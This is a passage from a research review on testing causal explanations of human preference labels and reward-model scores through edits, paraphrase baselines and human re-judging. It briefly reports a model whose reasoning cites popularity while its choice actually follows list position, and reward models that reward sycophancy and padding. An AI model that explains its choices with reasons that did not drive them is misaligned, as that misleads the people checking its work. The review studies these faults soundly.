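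A model's own reasoning can also omit the main cause of its choice. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and it cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out position when they explained their choice of stockings.

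Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is only a proxy for harder cases, since anyone with access to the model could run the edit. They did not let the tools change prompts or activations, so nobody knows how many of the effects were predictable without running the experiment. All three tools read activations, and other kinds of tools might do better. The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits as the truth, not on the investigator's written explanations, many of which probably miss important causes.

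The 50-point threshold matters most for preference data, because it selects behaviours with one strong cause, while annotators may respond to many weak ones. In PRISM, the rule favouring overly long responses matched only 58% of the labels it applied to. Even if length caused that whole pattern, changing the length might alter far fewer than half of the choices.

### Testing a constitution in this way

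Researchers could adapt the test to a constitution by writing new pairs in which features that usually occur together favour different responses. For example, one response might be more thorough and the other longer. People would have to label these pairs, because a language model's labels would show only that model's preferences. Ideally, the labellers would be the original annotators, or similar people who also judge some of the original pairs. Otherwise, a failed prediction might only mean that the new group has different tastes.

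A reader would predict the new labels with and without the constitution. The length rule from the 100-pair example would fail on every new pair in which the more thorough response is shorter. Using several readers would be best, because language models often disagree about which response a principle favours.

Detecting weak influences would require many judgements. A change of ten percentage points in how often people choose a response takes about 400 judgements of each version to detect, though researchers could spread these over many pairs. The expense of human labels is a serious obstacle compared with CHIVE, where an investigation costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Researchers could reduce the expense by taking two constitutions with similar reconstruction accuracy and collecting labels only on pairs where their predictions differ.

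Nobody appears to have run this test on a constitution extracted from human preferences. Clifford and colleagues used reconstruction accuracy as their main measure, which they list as a limitation. They suggest flagging pairs on which different judges or voting rules disagree, for people to inspect. The test might start with those pairs, but their existing labels would not be enough, since the features in them may still occur together.

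## Editing one feature and measuring an AI judge's response

Researchers can have a reward model or AI judge score as many altered responses as their budget allows, so they can test an explanation of its choices by editing the feature the explanation names and measuring how the scores change, instead of checking how well a reader predicts those choices from the explanation.

Suppose the explanation is that a reward model favours longer responses. Let $X$ be a prompt, $Y(1)$ a long response and $Y(0)$ a short one that is otherwise identical, and let $R$ be the score. The average effect of length is

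$$\text{average effect}=\mathbb E\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

An effect of 0.5 would mean that making a response long raises its score by half a point on average. The average effect can differ between responses that already have the feature and those that lack it. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower its score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful would raise it. Measuring the effect is difficult in practice because a dataset contains only one version of each response and someone has to write the other.

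### Rewriting the rewrite

In RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, a language model writes the missing version. The researchers first label each response as having or lacking the feature. GPT-4o then rewrites each response to reverse this, with instructions to change nothing else, and rewrites the result to restore the feature to its original state. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it. The estimate is the average of these differences and does not use the original response's score.

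The second rewrite is necessary because GPT-4o makes other changes along the way. To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and left the other reviews alone. GPT-4o corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. These are the scores for one review:

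| Version | First word | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | Great | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | It | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Neither rewrite has typos, so the effect of correcting them cancels out. As the researchers added more typos to the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

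Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it in both directions. Other changes occur in only one direction. One of the published samples lists what a degree in criminal justice can provide. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to what the degree cannot provide, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning and scored 0.109. For this response, RATE attributes the 0.07 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the first rewrite also reversed the answer's meaning.

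Length has the same problem, because a rewriter can hardly lengthen an answer without adding content. The experiment measures the combined effect of length and information if the instructions allow new information, or the effect of padding if they allow only filler. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instructions changes the feature being studied.

When they applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of responses with and without each feature gave. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may mainly be an artefact of such comparisons. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persist, along with overconfidence and sycophancy (telling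 users what they want to hear). The two findings are compatible if the models differ, or if extra length helps some responses and hurts others, making the average effect small.

### Adding a behaviour and removing it

RATE measures the average effect of a feature that the researchers chose in advance, whereas *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of individual choices. A language model, the explainer, is given a prompt and two responses and is told which response the reward model scored higher. It then writes short statements, called mechanisms, of what the reward model may have favoured in that pair, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

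To test a mechanism $m$, a second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scoring response $y^H$. The reward model $r$ scores both edited responses. The mechanism passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it:

$$r(y^L_{+m})-r(y^L)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(y^H_{-m})-r(y^H)<0$$

One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response described cattle at length before stating, confusingly, that they cannot fly. When the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring response began with this fact, and its score fell from 7.06 to 5.75 when the editor moved the fact after the reasons. The mechanism about answering directly therefore passed both tests.

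He and colleagues also tested whether each mechanism could predict which response scored higher. GPT-5-mini read one mechanism and the two responses in random order, then picked the response that fitted the mechanism better or declared a tie. The prediction was correct if the chosen response had the higher score. This test is easier than reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs because the explainer had already seen which response won. An accurate description of any feature that only the winner has will pass, whether or not that feature affected the score.

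The researchers trained small language models as explainers in two stages. The models first learned to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs. They then proposed several mechanisms for each of about 4,000 pairs, the researchers ran both edits on every proposal, and the models learned to favour mechanisms that had passed both edits over ones that had not. The test used 300 new pairs with three mechanisms for each. In the table, "trained" is the explainer with the highest share of mechanisms that passed both edits. Contrastive Explanations is an earlier method in which GPT-4o selects attributes from a fixed list.

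| Reward model | Explanations | Correct prediction | Passed addition | Passed removal | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Contrastive Explanations | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| FsfairX | Trained | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | Contrastive Explanations | 72.1% | 29.7% | 28.5% | 23.1% |
| Skywork | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
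| Skywork | Trained | 86.2% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | Contrastive Explanations | 73.7% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| RM-Mistral | GPT-4o | 76.9% | 48.8% | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| RM-Mistral | Trained | 87.5% | 61.0% | 56.1% | 45.3% |

The improvement does not seem to be due to a lucky training run. With RM-Mistral, three training runs from different random starting points gave between 42.9% and 44.5% for both edits, and each run beat GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin.

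### Does prediction overstate causal support?

On FsfairX, three quarters of GPT-4o's explanations identified the preferred response, but only about a third passed both edits. Prediction accuracy also didn't show which method was better. GPT-4o's explanations and Contrastive Explanations predicted equally well, but GPT-4o's passed both edits far more often. On Skywork, one of the small explainers, before it had learned from any edits, predicted fewer preferences than Contrastive Explanations (60.8% against 72.1%), but more of its mechanisms passed both edits (27.1% against 23.1%).

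On the other hand, both measures rose with training, even though the explainers learned only from the results of edits. This suggests that prediction is some evidence of causal support, but the two tests also share a requirement, because a mechanism that describes both responses equally well, or the loser better, fails the prediction test and will rarely pass both edits. If every mechanism that passed both edits also predicted correctly, then 48% of GPT-4o's correct predictors on FsfairX passed both edits, compared with 53% of the trained explainer's. On the other two reward models, the share rose by only four and two points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from describing the differences between responses more accurately, and less from picking out the differences that mattered.

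A failed edit does not prove an explanation wrong. Before editing, a language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scoring response and largely absent from the other, and the editor may decline if no small change would work. The published percentages cover nearly all of the 900 mechanisms, so those that failed the check or that the editor declined probably count as failures. On FsfairX, 46% of GPT-4o's mechanisms failed both edits, compared with the roughly 25% expected if each edit had moved the score up or down at random. Many of these mechanisms may never have received a usable edit, or may have described a difference that was not there.

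He and colleagues checked the quality of the edits by having two language models grade edits of 50 pairs on whether they changed the intended behaviour and little else. The average grades were above 9 out of 10. One grader, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, but the other gave similar grades. The check does not cover edits that GPT-5-mini declined to make. A good edit can also fail to change the judge's response even though the feature is a genuine cause. For example, a reward model may give a higher score for a closing summary only when the answer it summarises is correct.

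### How large a change counts

A feature passes if editing it moves the score in the expected direction, however slightly. One response about ocean waves ended by suggesting that the user specify the type of wave. Deleting this suggestion lowered the score by 0.31, so it passed, although the two responses were 8.8 points apart. The suggestion may have contributed to the preference, but it explains very little of it. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to ignore superficial cues, also records whether an edit reverses the model's preference. Requiring a reversal would be stricter, but it would reject features that matter only in combination with others.

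Because there is no minimum, some mechanisms will pass by luck. Suppose an edit that has nothing to do with the true cause raises a score with probability $p$, independently for each response. The chance that it raises the lower score and reduces the higher one is

$$p(1-p)\le \tfrac14$$

Requiring both edits to succeed offers some protection against an editor that tends to improve whatever it edits, because additions would pass too easily but removals would fail more often. Even so, the chance level could be as high as 25%, which makes the trained explainer's 48.4% more convincing than GPT-4o's 35.6%. He and colleagues could have measured the chance level, since they also produced random edits. They report quality grades for the random edits, but not how often those edits changed the scores in the required directions.

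The method can still be useful to developers. One prompt asked for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$, which is $v=-1$. The higher-scoring response showed several steps and gave 24, while the other gave only the answer 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to responses that showed their working, even when the answer was wrong.

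He and colleagues used such findings to retrain the reward models. They identified superficial behaviours that raised RM-Mistral's scores, such as padding or repeating the user's details, and added them to responses people had rejected. After training on these examples, its accuracy on a benchmark of misleading responses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted edits accounted for less than a third of the gain. On a second benchmark, which measures biases, they accounted for most of the gain.

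### Every edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to these tests is that changing one feature of a text always changes others. In the example about waves, the editor was supposed to add a line to the lower-scoring response asking for the type of wave. Instead, it replaced the last line, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with that request. The score rose by 2.5 points, but removing an irrelevant question may have helped as much as adding a relevant one.

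Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions, each about a patient. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The model may simply be sensitive to any change of wording, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence that gender influences its diagnoses.

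Statisticians call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with the particular words that express it. A text can indicate that a patient is female in many ways, and each may affect the answer differently, so there is no single correct value for the effect of gender. Yang and colleagues propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. The shares need to match because paraphrasing more of the text can change more answers. On one question about treating patients at home, a model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text and 14% when they altered 60%.

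A reanalysis applied this comparison to an earlier study, which had concluded that language models' medical advice depends on patients' gender and writing style. It covered two models, three questions and four kinds of edit, with five ways of measuring the difference. Only five of the 120 tests were statistically significant, and all five involved colourful language given to the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing. With only 100 patient descriptions, the reanalysis could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

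The method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. In another experiment, a model classified 4,472 biographies as describing professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. This would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but the model was usually so certain that its answer stayed the same.

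This last result suggests that edits to a reward model's inputs most need a paraphrase baseline when the scores aren't averaged over many responses. RATE averages over thousands, so if rewording raises some scores and lowers others at random, those changes largely cancel and have little effect on its estimates. He and colleagues test each mechanism on a single pair, so the random changes can't cancel. They could paraphrase both responses, match the size of the real edits, and count how often the scores move in the required directions by chance.

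### Features that come in bundles

A paraphrase baseline doesn't solve the problem if changing one feature regularly changes others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 13 styles that developers commonly request from chatbots, such as friendly, professional and curious. They asked eight models to answer messages in each style and with no style instruction, keeping the length about the same. A judge then compared each styled answer with a neutral one on all 13 styles. If requesting one style had no effect on another, the styled answers should win about 50% of the comparisons on that other style.

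The win rate for unrequested qualities differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and by at least ten points for 59.1% of the combinations. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly answer made it less professional in six of the eight models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the judge rated the friendly answer more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons. The friendly answers contained reassurance, offers of further help, and words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", which made them both warmer and less formal.

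Cho and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the most striking side effect in each model. The table shows the average change in win rates, in percentage points. For the side effect, a positive number means a change in the desired direction.

| Correction | Requested style | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naming both qualities in the prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | −21.9 | +19.2 |
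| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −26.9 | +29.8 |
| Training on corrected answers | −22.1 | +26.6 |

The simplest method, asking for an answer that is, for example, "friendly but professional", had the best balance, but every method weakened the requested style. The models wrote new answers instead of editing existing ones, so the side effects may be larger than those of a careful edit. Some of the shifts may also come from the judge, because a single language model rated all the qualities and may associate them with each other. Still, an editor who makes a response friendlier will probably use many of the same warm phrases as these models did.

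Rewriting twice would not remove this error. If warm phrases make a response less formal, the friendly version is always less formal, even after the second rewrite. The reward model's score could then fall because of the lost formality, even if the model scores friendliness itself higher.

It may be impossible to edit a broad quality such as friendliness without changing anything else, in which case feature-level faithfulness can't be tested directly. Researchers can test a narrower principle instead, such as the effect of adding a greeting. They can also make a response friendlier in several ways and check whether the score changes similarly each time. Consistent results would make it less likely that one phrase or side effect is responsible. If the results vary, the principle is too vague to have a single effect.

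### Using edits to train reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses edited responses to train a reward model to score answers on chosen qualities. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of them. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version.

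Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that these rewrites may change other attributes too. A more accurate version may also be longer, for example. They therefore place the same two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so the reward model should learn not to favor the longer one for its length. On a standard benchmark, a reward model trained this way reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for one trained only on the original data. It was also less affected by changes of wording and irrelevant additions.

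However, a language model selected the important qualities and determined which rewritten answer was better. Applying RATE to such a reward model later might show a strong effect of accuracy, but that effect could come from these additional examples even if the annotators had paid little attention to accuracy.

### Why a reward model cannot stand in for its annotators

A reward model trained only on human labels may still respond to features that did not influence the annotators. It may learn to reward length from the 100 pairs in the length example, although the annotators cared only about thoroughness. An intervention test would then correctly show that length affects the reward model. A reward model may also fail to learn something that the annotators cared about.

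Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from the annotators or the correlations in their data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. The researchers scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

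Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships. The original language models showed the same contrast before any training on preferences, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Single words are an unusual test, and full answers to ordinary questions may produce smaller differences. But if two reward models trained on the same labels rank "freedom" and "love" differently, at least one of them must differ from the annotators' preferences.

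Reward models can also have preferences that few people would share. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that one leading reward model often favours responses with redundant spacing. When He et al. searched for superficial behaviours, they considered only pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people.

To understand what a chatbot may learn from a reward model, a developer needs to know how the model's scores change when responses are edited. For someone explaining the original dataset, these changes only suggest which features might have mattered to the annotators. Confirming that those features mattered would require people to judge the edited responses.

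## Editing one feature and asking people again

The most direct test of feature-level faithfulness for human data is an intervention test in which researchers edit one feature of a response and ask people to judge the edited versions. To test the principle "choose the response with more technical language", people would compare two versions of an answer that differ only in how technical the language is.

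In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five features common in chatbots' writing: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it, following the RATE procedure. People compared the two rewrites. In one example, the plain version states that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the version with jargon that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

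Three people judged each pair. They could declare a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited the judges online, except for the vagueness pairs. Those pairs concerned research on language processing, so the researchers judged them themselves, although they knew what the study was about.

For comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 existing preference pairs from Skywork, which merges several datasets, including HelpSteer2. They treat its labels as human choices, although some of its sources are partly synthetic. When only one response in a pair had lists, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. The table compares these rates with people's choices on the edited pairs and with the average choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

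| Feature | Existing labels favour it | People choose the version with more of it | Reward models choose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | – | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Sycophancy | – | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | – | much less often than reward models | about 61% |

For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the feature's correlation with human choices was about the same in the existing labels as in the edited pairs. The correlation for structure was stronger in the edited pairs, and the one for jargon reversed. The human percentages come from 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so they could be off by up to ten points, but the changes for structure and jargon are much larger.

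### What changed when the feature was isolated

The results for jargon are consistent with it being a proxy feature. The principle "choose the more technical response" predicts the existing labels slightly better than chance, so a method that looks for predictive principles could extract it. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the plainer one about four times out of five. In ordinary data, responses with technical terms may also contain more expert knowledge, and people may choose them for that knowledge.

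Other explanations are possible because the two sets of labels came from different people and different prompts. The edited answers were responses to single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, fewer of which may have called for technical language. The editing instructions also created an unusually strong contrast, since one was to use terminology suited to technically proficient readers and the other was to use language that non-experts could easily understand. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may make it more noticeable.

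In the length test, GPT-4o had to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so the test mostly measured the effect of padding. People rejected the longer version in about two thirds of the pairs. Length had the largest positive weight of any feature in the PRISM ratings, but longer answers there could also contain more information, so the two results are compatible. The published agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a majority choice, compared with 40 of 95 for structure.

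The preference for structure is the clearest case of an association that survived editing. However, the published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs meant to test structure did not isolate it.

The increase from 65.5% to about 90% does not mean that the existing labels understated the importance of structure. Suppose that structure matters only when two responses are otherwise about equally good, and that in all other pairs the content decides, without favouring either format. If 40% of ordinary pairs are that close, people will choose the structured response in

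$$0.4\times 0.90+0.6\times 0.50=0.66$$

of all pairs, which is almost exactly the rate in the existing labels. In an edited pair, people have little else to base their choice on, so a feature that only breaks ties can look decisive. The test can therefore support the claim that structure affects choices without showing how many of a dataset's labels structure explains.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

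The reward models gave padded text higher scores, but people disliked the padding. Anyone who ran the length test only on these models would therefore be wrong about the direction of length's effect on people's preferences.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. Reward models chose the sycophantic version nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Three language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

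Human judgements also matter when developers try to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on examples in which the response with the added feature always lost. This reduced the models' preference for jargon by about 26 percentage points, bringing it close to the human rate. After the same retraining for structure, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. This increase is within the margin of error, but one would expect a rise because the training penalised a feature that people liked.

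The human test was fairly cheap. Participants received one dollar per submission, so 300 judgements cost about $300 per feature, excluding the platform's fees. 300 judgements are enough to detect effects as large as these.

### One edit with two different effects

Even a carefully measured effect may apply only to certain kinds of text. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who describe a personal conflict on Reddit and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took only the replies that answered yes and had a language model rewrite each one to be more receptive, meaning more willing to engage with the other person's view while still disagreeing. Such a reply might acknowledge how the situation looked to the poster before explaining what the poster did wrong.

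In the study, 200 participants each judged five of 100 posts. They first gave their own opinion of the conflict, then read the original reply and the rewrite side by side without knowing which was which. People wrote half of the original replies, and language models wrote the rest.

| | Replies written by people | Replies written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in receptiveness, in standard deviations | 2.70 | 2.20 |
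| Average change in length, in words | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| Increase in quality rating, on a seven-point scale | 1.50 | 0.13 |

The rewrites raised the ratings of human replies more than ten times as much as those of model replies. The edits to human replies were somewhat larger, but this explains little of the difference. For each standard deviation of added receptiveness, the quality rating rose by about 0.56 points for human replies and 0.06 for model replies.

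Isley and colleagues' explanation is that model replies had less to gain because they started out 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human ones. Reddit comments can be very blunt, and one of the least receptive in the collection ends with "Grow up and be a damn parent."

A second measure supports this explanation. Participants indicated which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, on a scale from −2 for the original to +2 for the rewrite. The average was 1.00 for human replies and 0.24 for model replies. Preference for the rewrite fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation increase in the original's receptiveness. At that rate, the difference in the originals' receptiveness would account for about 0.49 points of the 0.76-point gap. But the 0.35 estimate comes from human and model replies pooled together, so it partly reflects the gap it is meant to explain.

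The editing also differed. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human comments with a prompt designed for them, while each model rewrote its own replies with a more general prompt. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also be more fluent, which would help a hastily written comment more than a chatbot's answer. They could check this by having the same model rewrite the human comments without making them more receptive.

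Whatever the explanation, the principle "choose the more receptive response" would describe a strong influence on choices between human comments but a very weak one on choices between chatbot answers. A constitution that includes the principle without specifying the setting omits this difference. Most preference datasets contain chatbot answers, so the weaker effect is more relevant to them.

The name given to a feature also matters, because a method that extracts principles from people's choices could describe a preference for receptive comments as a taste for flattery or for considerate disagreement. When the researchers made human comments more receptive, an automated test also rated them as more sycophantic, since both measures count behaviour such as validating the poster's feelings. In this experiment, both replies told the poster that they were in the wrong, so participants could not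 have preferred the rewrite for taking the poster's side. The preference was also at least as strong among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.66 points higher.

### Confidence and perceived accuracy

A feature can affect choices by changing how people perceive some other quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence of this with older chatbots. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group checked the answers for errors, a second rated their overall quality and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers marked as containing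 a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by recruited checkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The recruited checkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per row and knew what they were looking for, so the true error rates are uncertain. Still, the checkers missed many errors in assertive answers, even though they had instructions to look facts up.

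This supports the possibility that annotators who sincerely choose for accuracy judge it by how confident an answer sounds.

The experiment does not fully establish this, because the models wrote new answers instead of editing existing ones. For a question about how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe when prompted to be assertive. When prompted to be cautious, it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin, followed by an explanation of how to make ordinary gin. People would have good reason to prefer the recipe whatever its tone. Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

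A separate check found a similar problem with perceived accuracy. The researchers showed people some answers that belonged to a different question. People marked these as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although an irrelevant answer can still be true. An edit that makes an answer less relevant could therefore lower its perceived accuracy, even if it changes none of the facts.

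### Hypotheses found in data and then tested

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. Other researchers first searched data for features that predict people's decisions, then tested some of these features on new people or new texts. A test of an extracted constitution would involve similar steps.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, applied the approach to judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from defendants' mugshots. It predicted them better than people did, but nobody could tell which facial features it relied on.

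The researchers used a second algorithm to alter artificial faces until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. For one face, it rose from 13% to 41%. They showed 54 people pairs of altered faces and asked them to guess which defendant the algorithm predicted judges would detain. At first, people did little better than random guessing, but with feedback they reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. The researchers then asked what distinguished the faces, and nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

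Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately had outsiders describe the faces, because they might have projected their own ideas onto them, as people do with inkblots. A language model that proposes principles after reading preference pairs could make the same mistake. As a further check, 343 other people rated 32,881 real mugshots for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with faces matched on grooming and found a second feature, a fuller or heavier face.

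Both features also predicted the judges' real decisions. The quarter of defendants who looked best groomed had a detention rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the quarter who looked worst groomed. The difference for heavy faces was 7 points. By comparison, the detention rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

Up to this point, the evidence was predictive. The researchers then ran an intervention test. They randomly altered mugshots to make the faces look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants acted as judges, deciding whom to detain after seeing a criminal record and a mugshot. They were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces, so the effects were in the directions the two hypotheses predicted.

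This is good evidence that the features can influence decisions about detention. But the participants were not judges, their decisions sent nobody to jail, and they lacked much of what a judge learns in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the experiment suggestive and say that proving what causes judges' decisions is beyond the scope of their article.

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross applied a similar approach to headlines, combining language models, machine learning and psychology experiments. Their data included more than 32,000 A/B tests, in which a publisher shows different headlines to different readers and compares the responses. They generated hypotheses about what attracts readers and tested some of them on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

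They highlight three results. Headlines that described physical reactions attracted more engagement, and those that focused on positive human behaviour attracted less. References to multimedia, such as videos, increased engagement in one setting and reduced it in the other. Multimedia mattered, as the third hypothesis predicted, but a rule such as "mention a video" would have reduced engagement in one of the two settings. The three results also do not provide a survival rate, which would require the total number of hypotheses tested and the number that failed.

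The tests in *Words That Work* used new data, but they did not isolate the features as an edit would. Two headlines in an A/B test can differ in many ways, and the posts are observational data.

### Separating discovery from estimation

Anyone who uses the same data to find a feature and measure its effect risks mistaking a coincidence for an effect. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, therefore use one half of the data to discover features and the other half to estimate their effects.

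The researchers collected 1,246 biographies of candidates for the US Congress and removed the names. They then asked 1,886 people to rate up to four randomly assigned biographies each, on a scale from 0 (very cold feelings towards the candidate) to 100 (very warm feelings). This gave 5,303 ratings.

The researchers used 2,651 of these ratings to find groups of words that helped to explain both the texts and people's responses to them. They compared several versions and settled on one with ten features before using the other half of the data. They looked for these features in that half without using its ratings, then estimated how each feature affected those ratings.

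| Feature of the biography | Estimated effect on the rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military service, second group of words | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Military service, first group of words | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Advanced degree | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Previous political office | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal career | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

The table contains five of the ten features. If none of the ten had any effect, at least one 95% confidence interval would still exclude zero about 40% of the time, so a single positive result would be weak evidence. Five positive results would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

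Splitting the data also keeps the feature definitions stable. When a method uses people's responses to define the features, one person's rating can change which features another person's text counts as having, so the effect that researchers want to estimate has no fixed definition. If they settle the definitions on the first half of the data, the responses in the second half can't alter them. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends a split-sample procedure for both reasons. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) also calls for human labelling to check that the differences a language model proposes between two groups of texts really exist.

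Fong and Grimmer separate discovery from testing and estimate the effect of each feature on people who received texts at random. Scoring a constitution on held-out pairs also separates discovery from testing, but it does not estimate these effects.

### Randomly assigned texts with correlated features

Fong and Grimmer first argued that randomly assigning texts to readers was enough to identify the effects of the texts' features, provided that the discovered features captured everything that mattered. They later concluded that this condition was too easy to violate. They explain in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that random assignment makes the readers of different texts comparable, but the texts can still differ in ways other than the feature being studied.

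Let $Z$ be 1 if a biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ be 1 if it mentions a humble upbringing, which the researchers have not measured. Suppose that military service adds $\tau$ points to a rating and a humble upbringing adds $\beta$. The difference between the average ratings of biographies with and without military service is then

$$\tau+\beta\,\big[\Pr(B=1\mid Z=1)-\Pr(B=1\mid Z=0)\big]$$

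If 60% of veterans' biographies mention a humble upbringing, compared with 30% of the others, and that mention adds five points, the estimated effect of military service will be 1.5 points too high. Asking more readers will not correct the error, because it comes from the texts. The same error can occur when an editor changes several features at once, as in the compound edits of AI judges' inputs.

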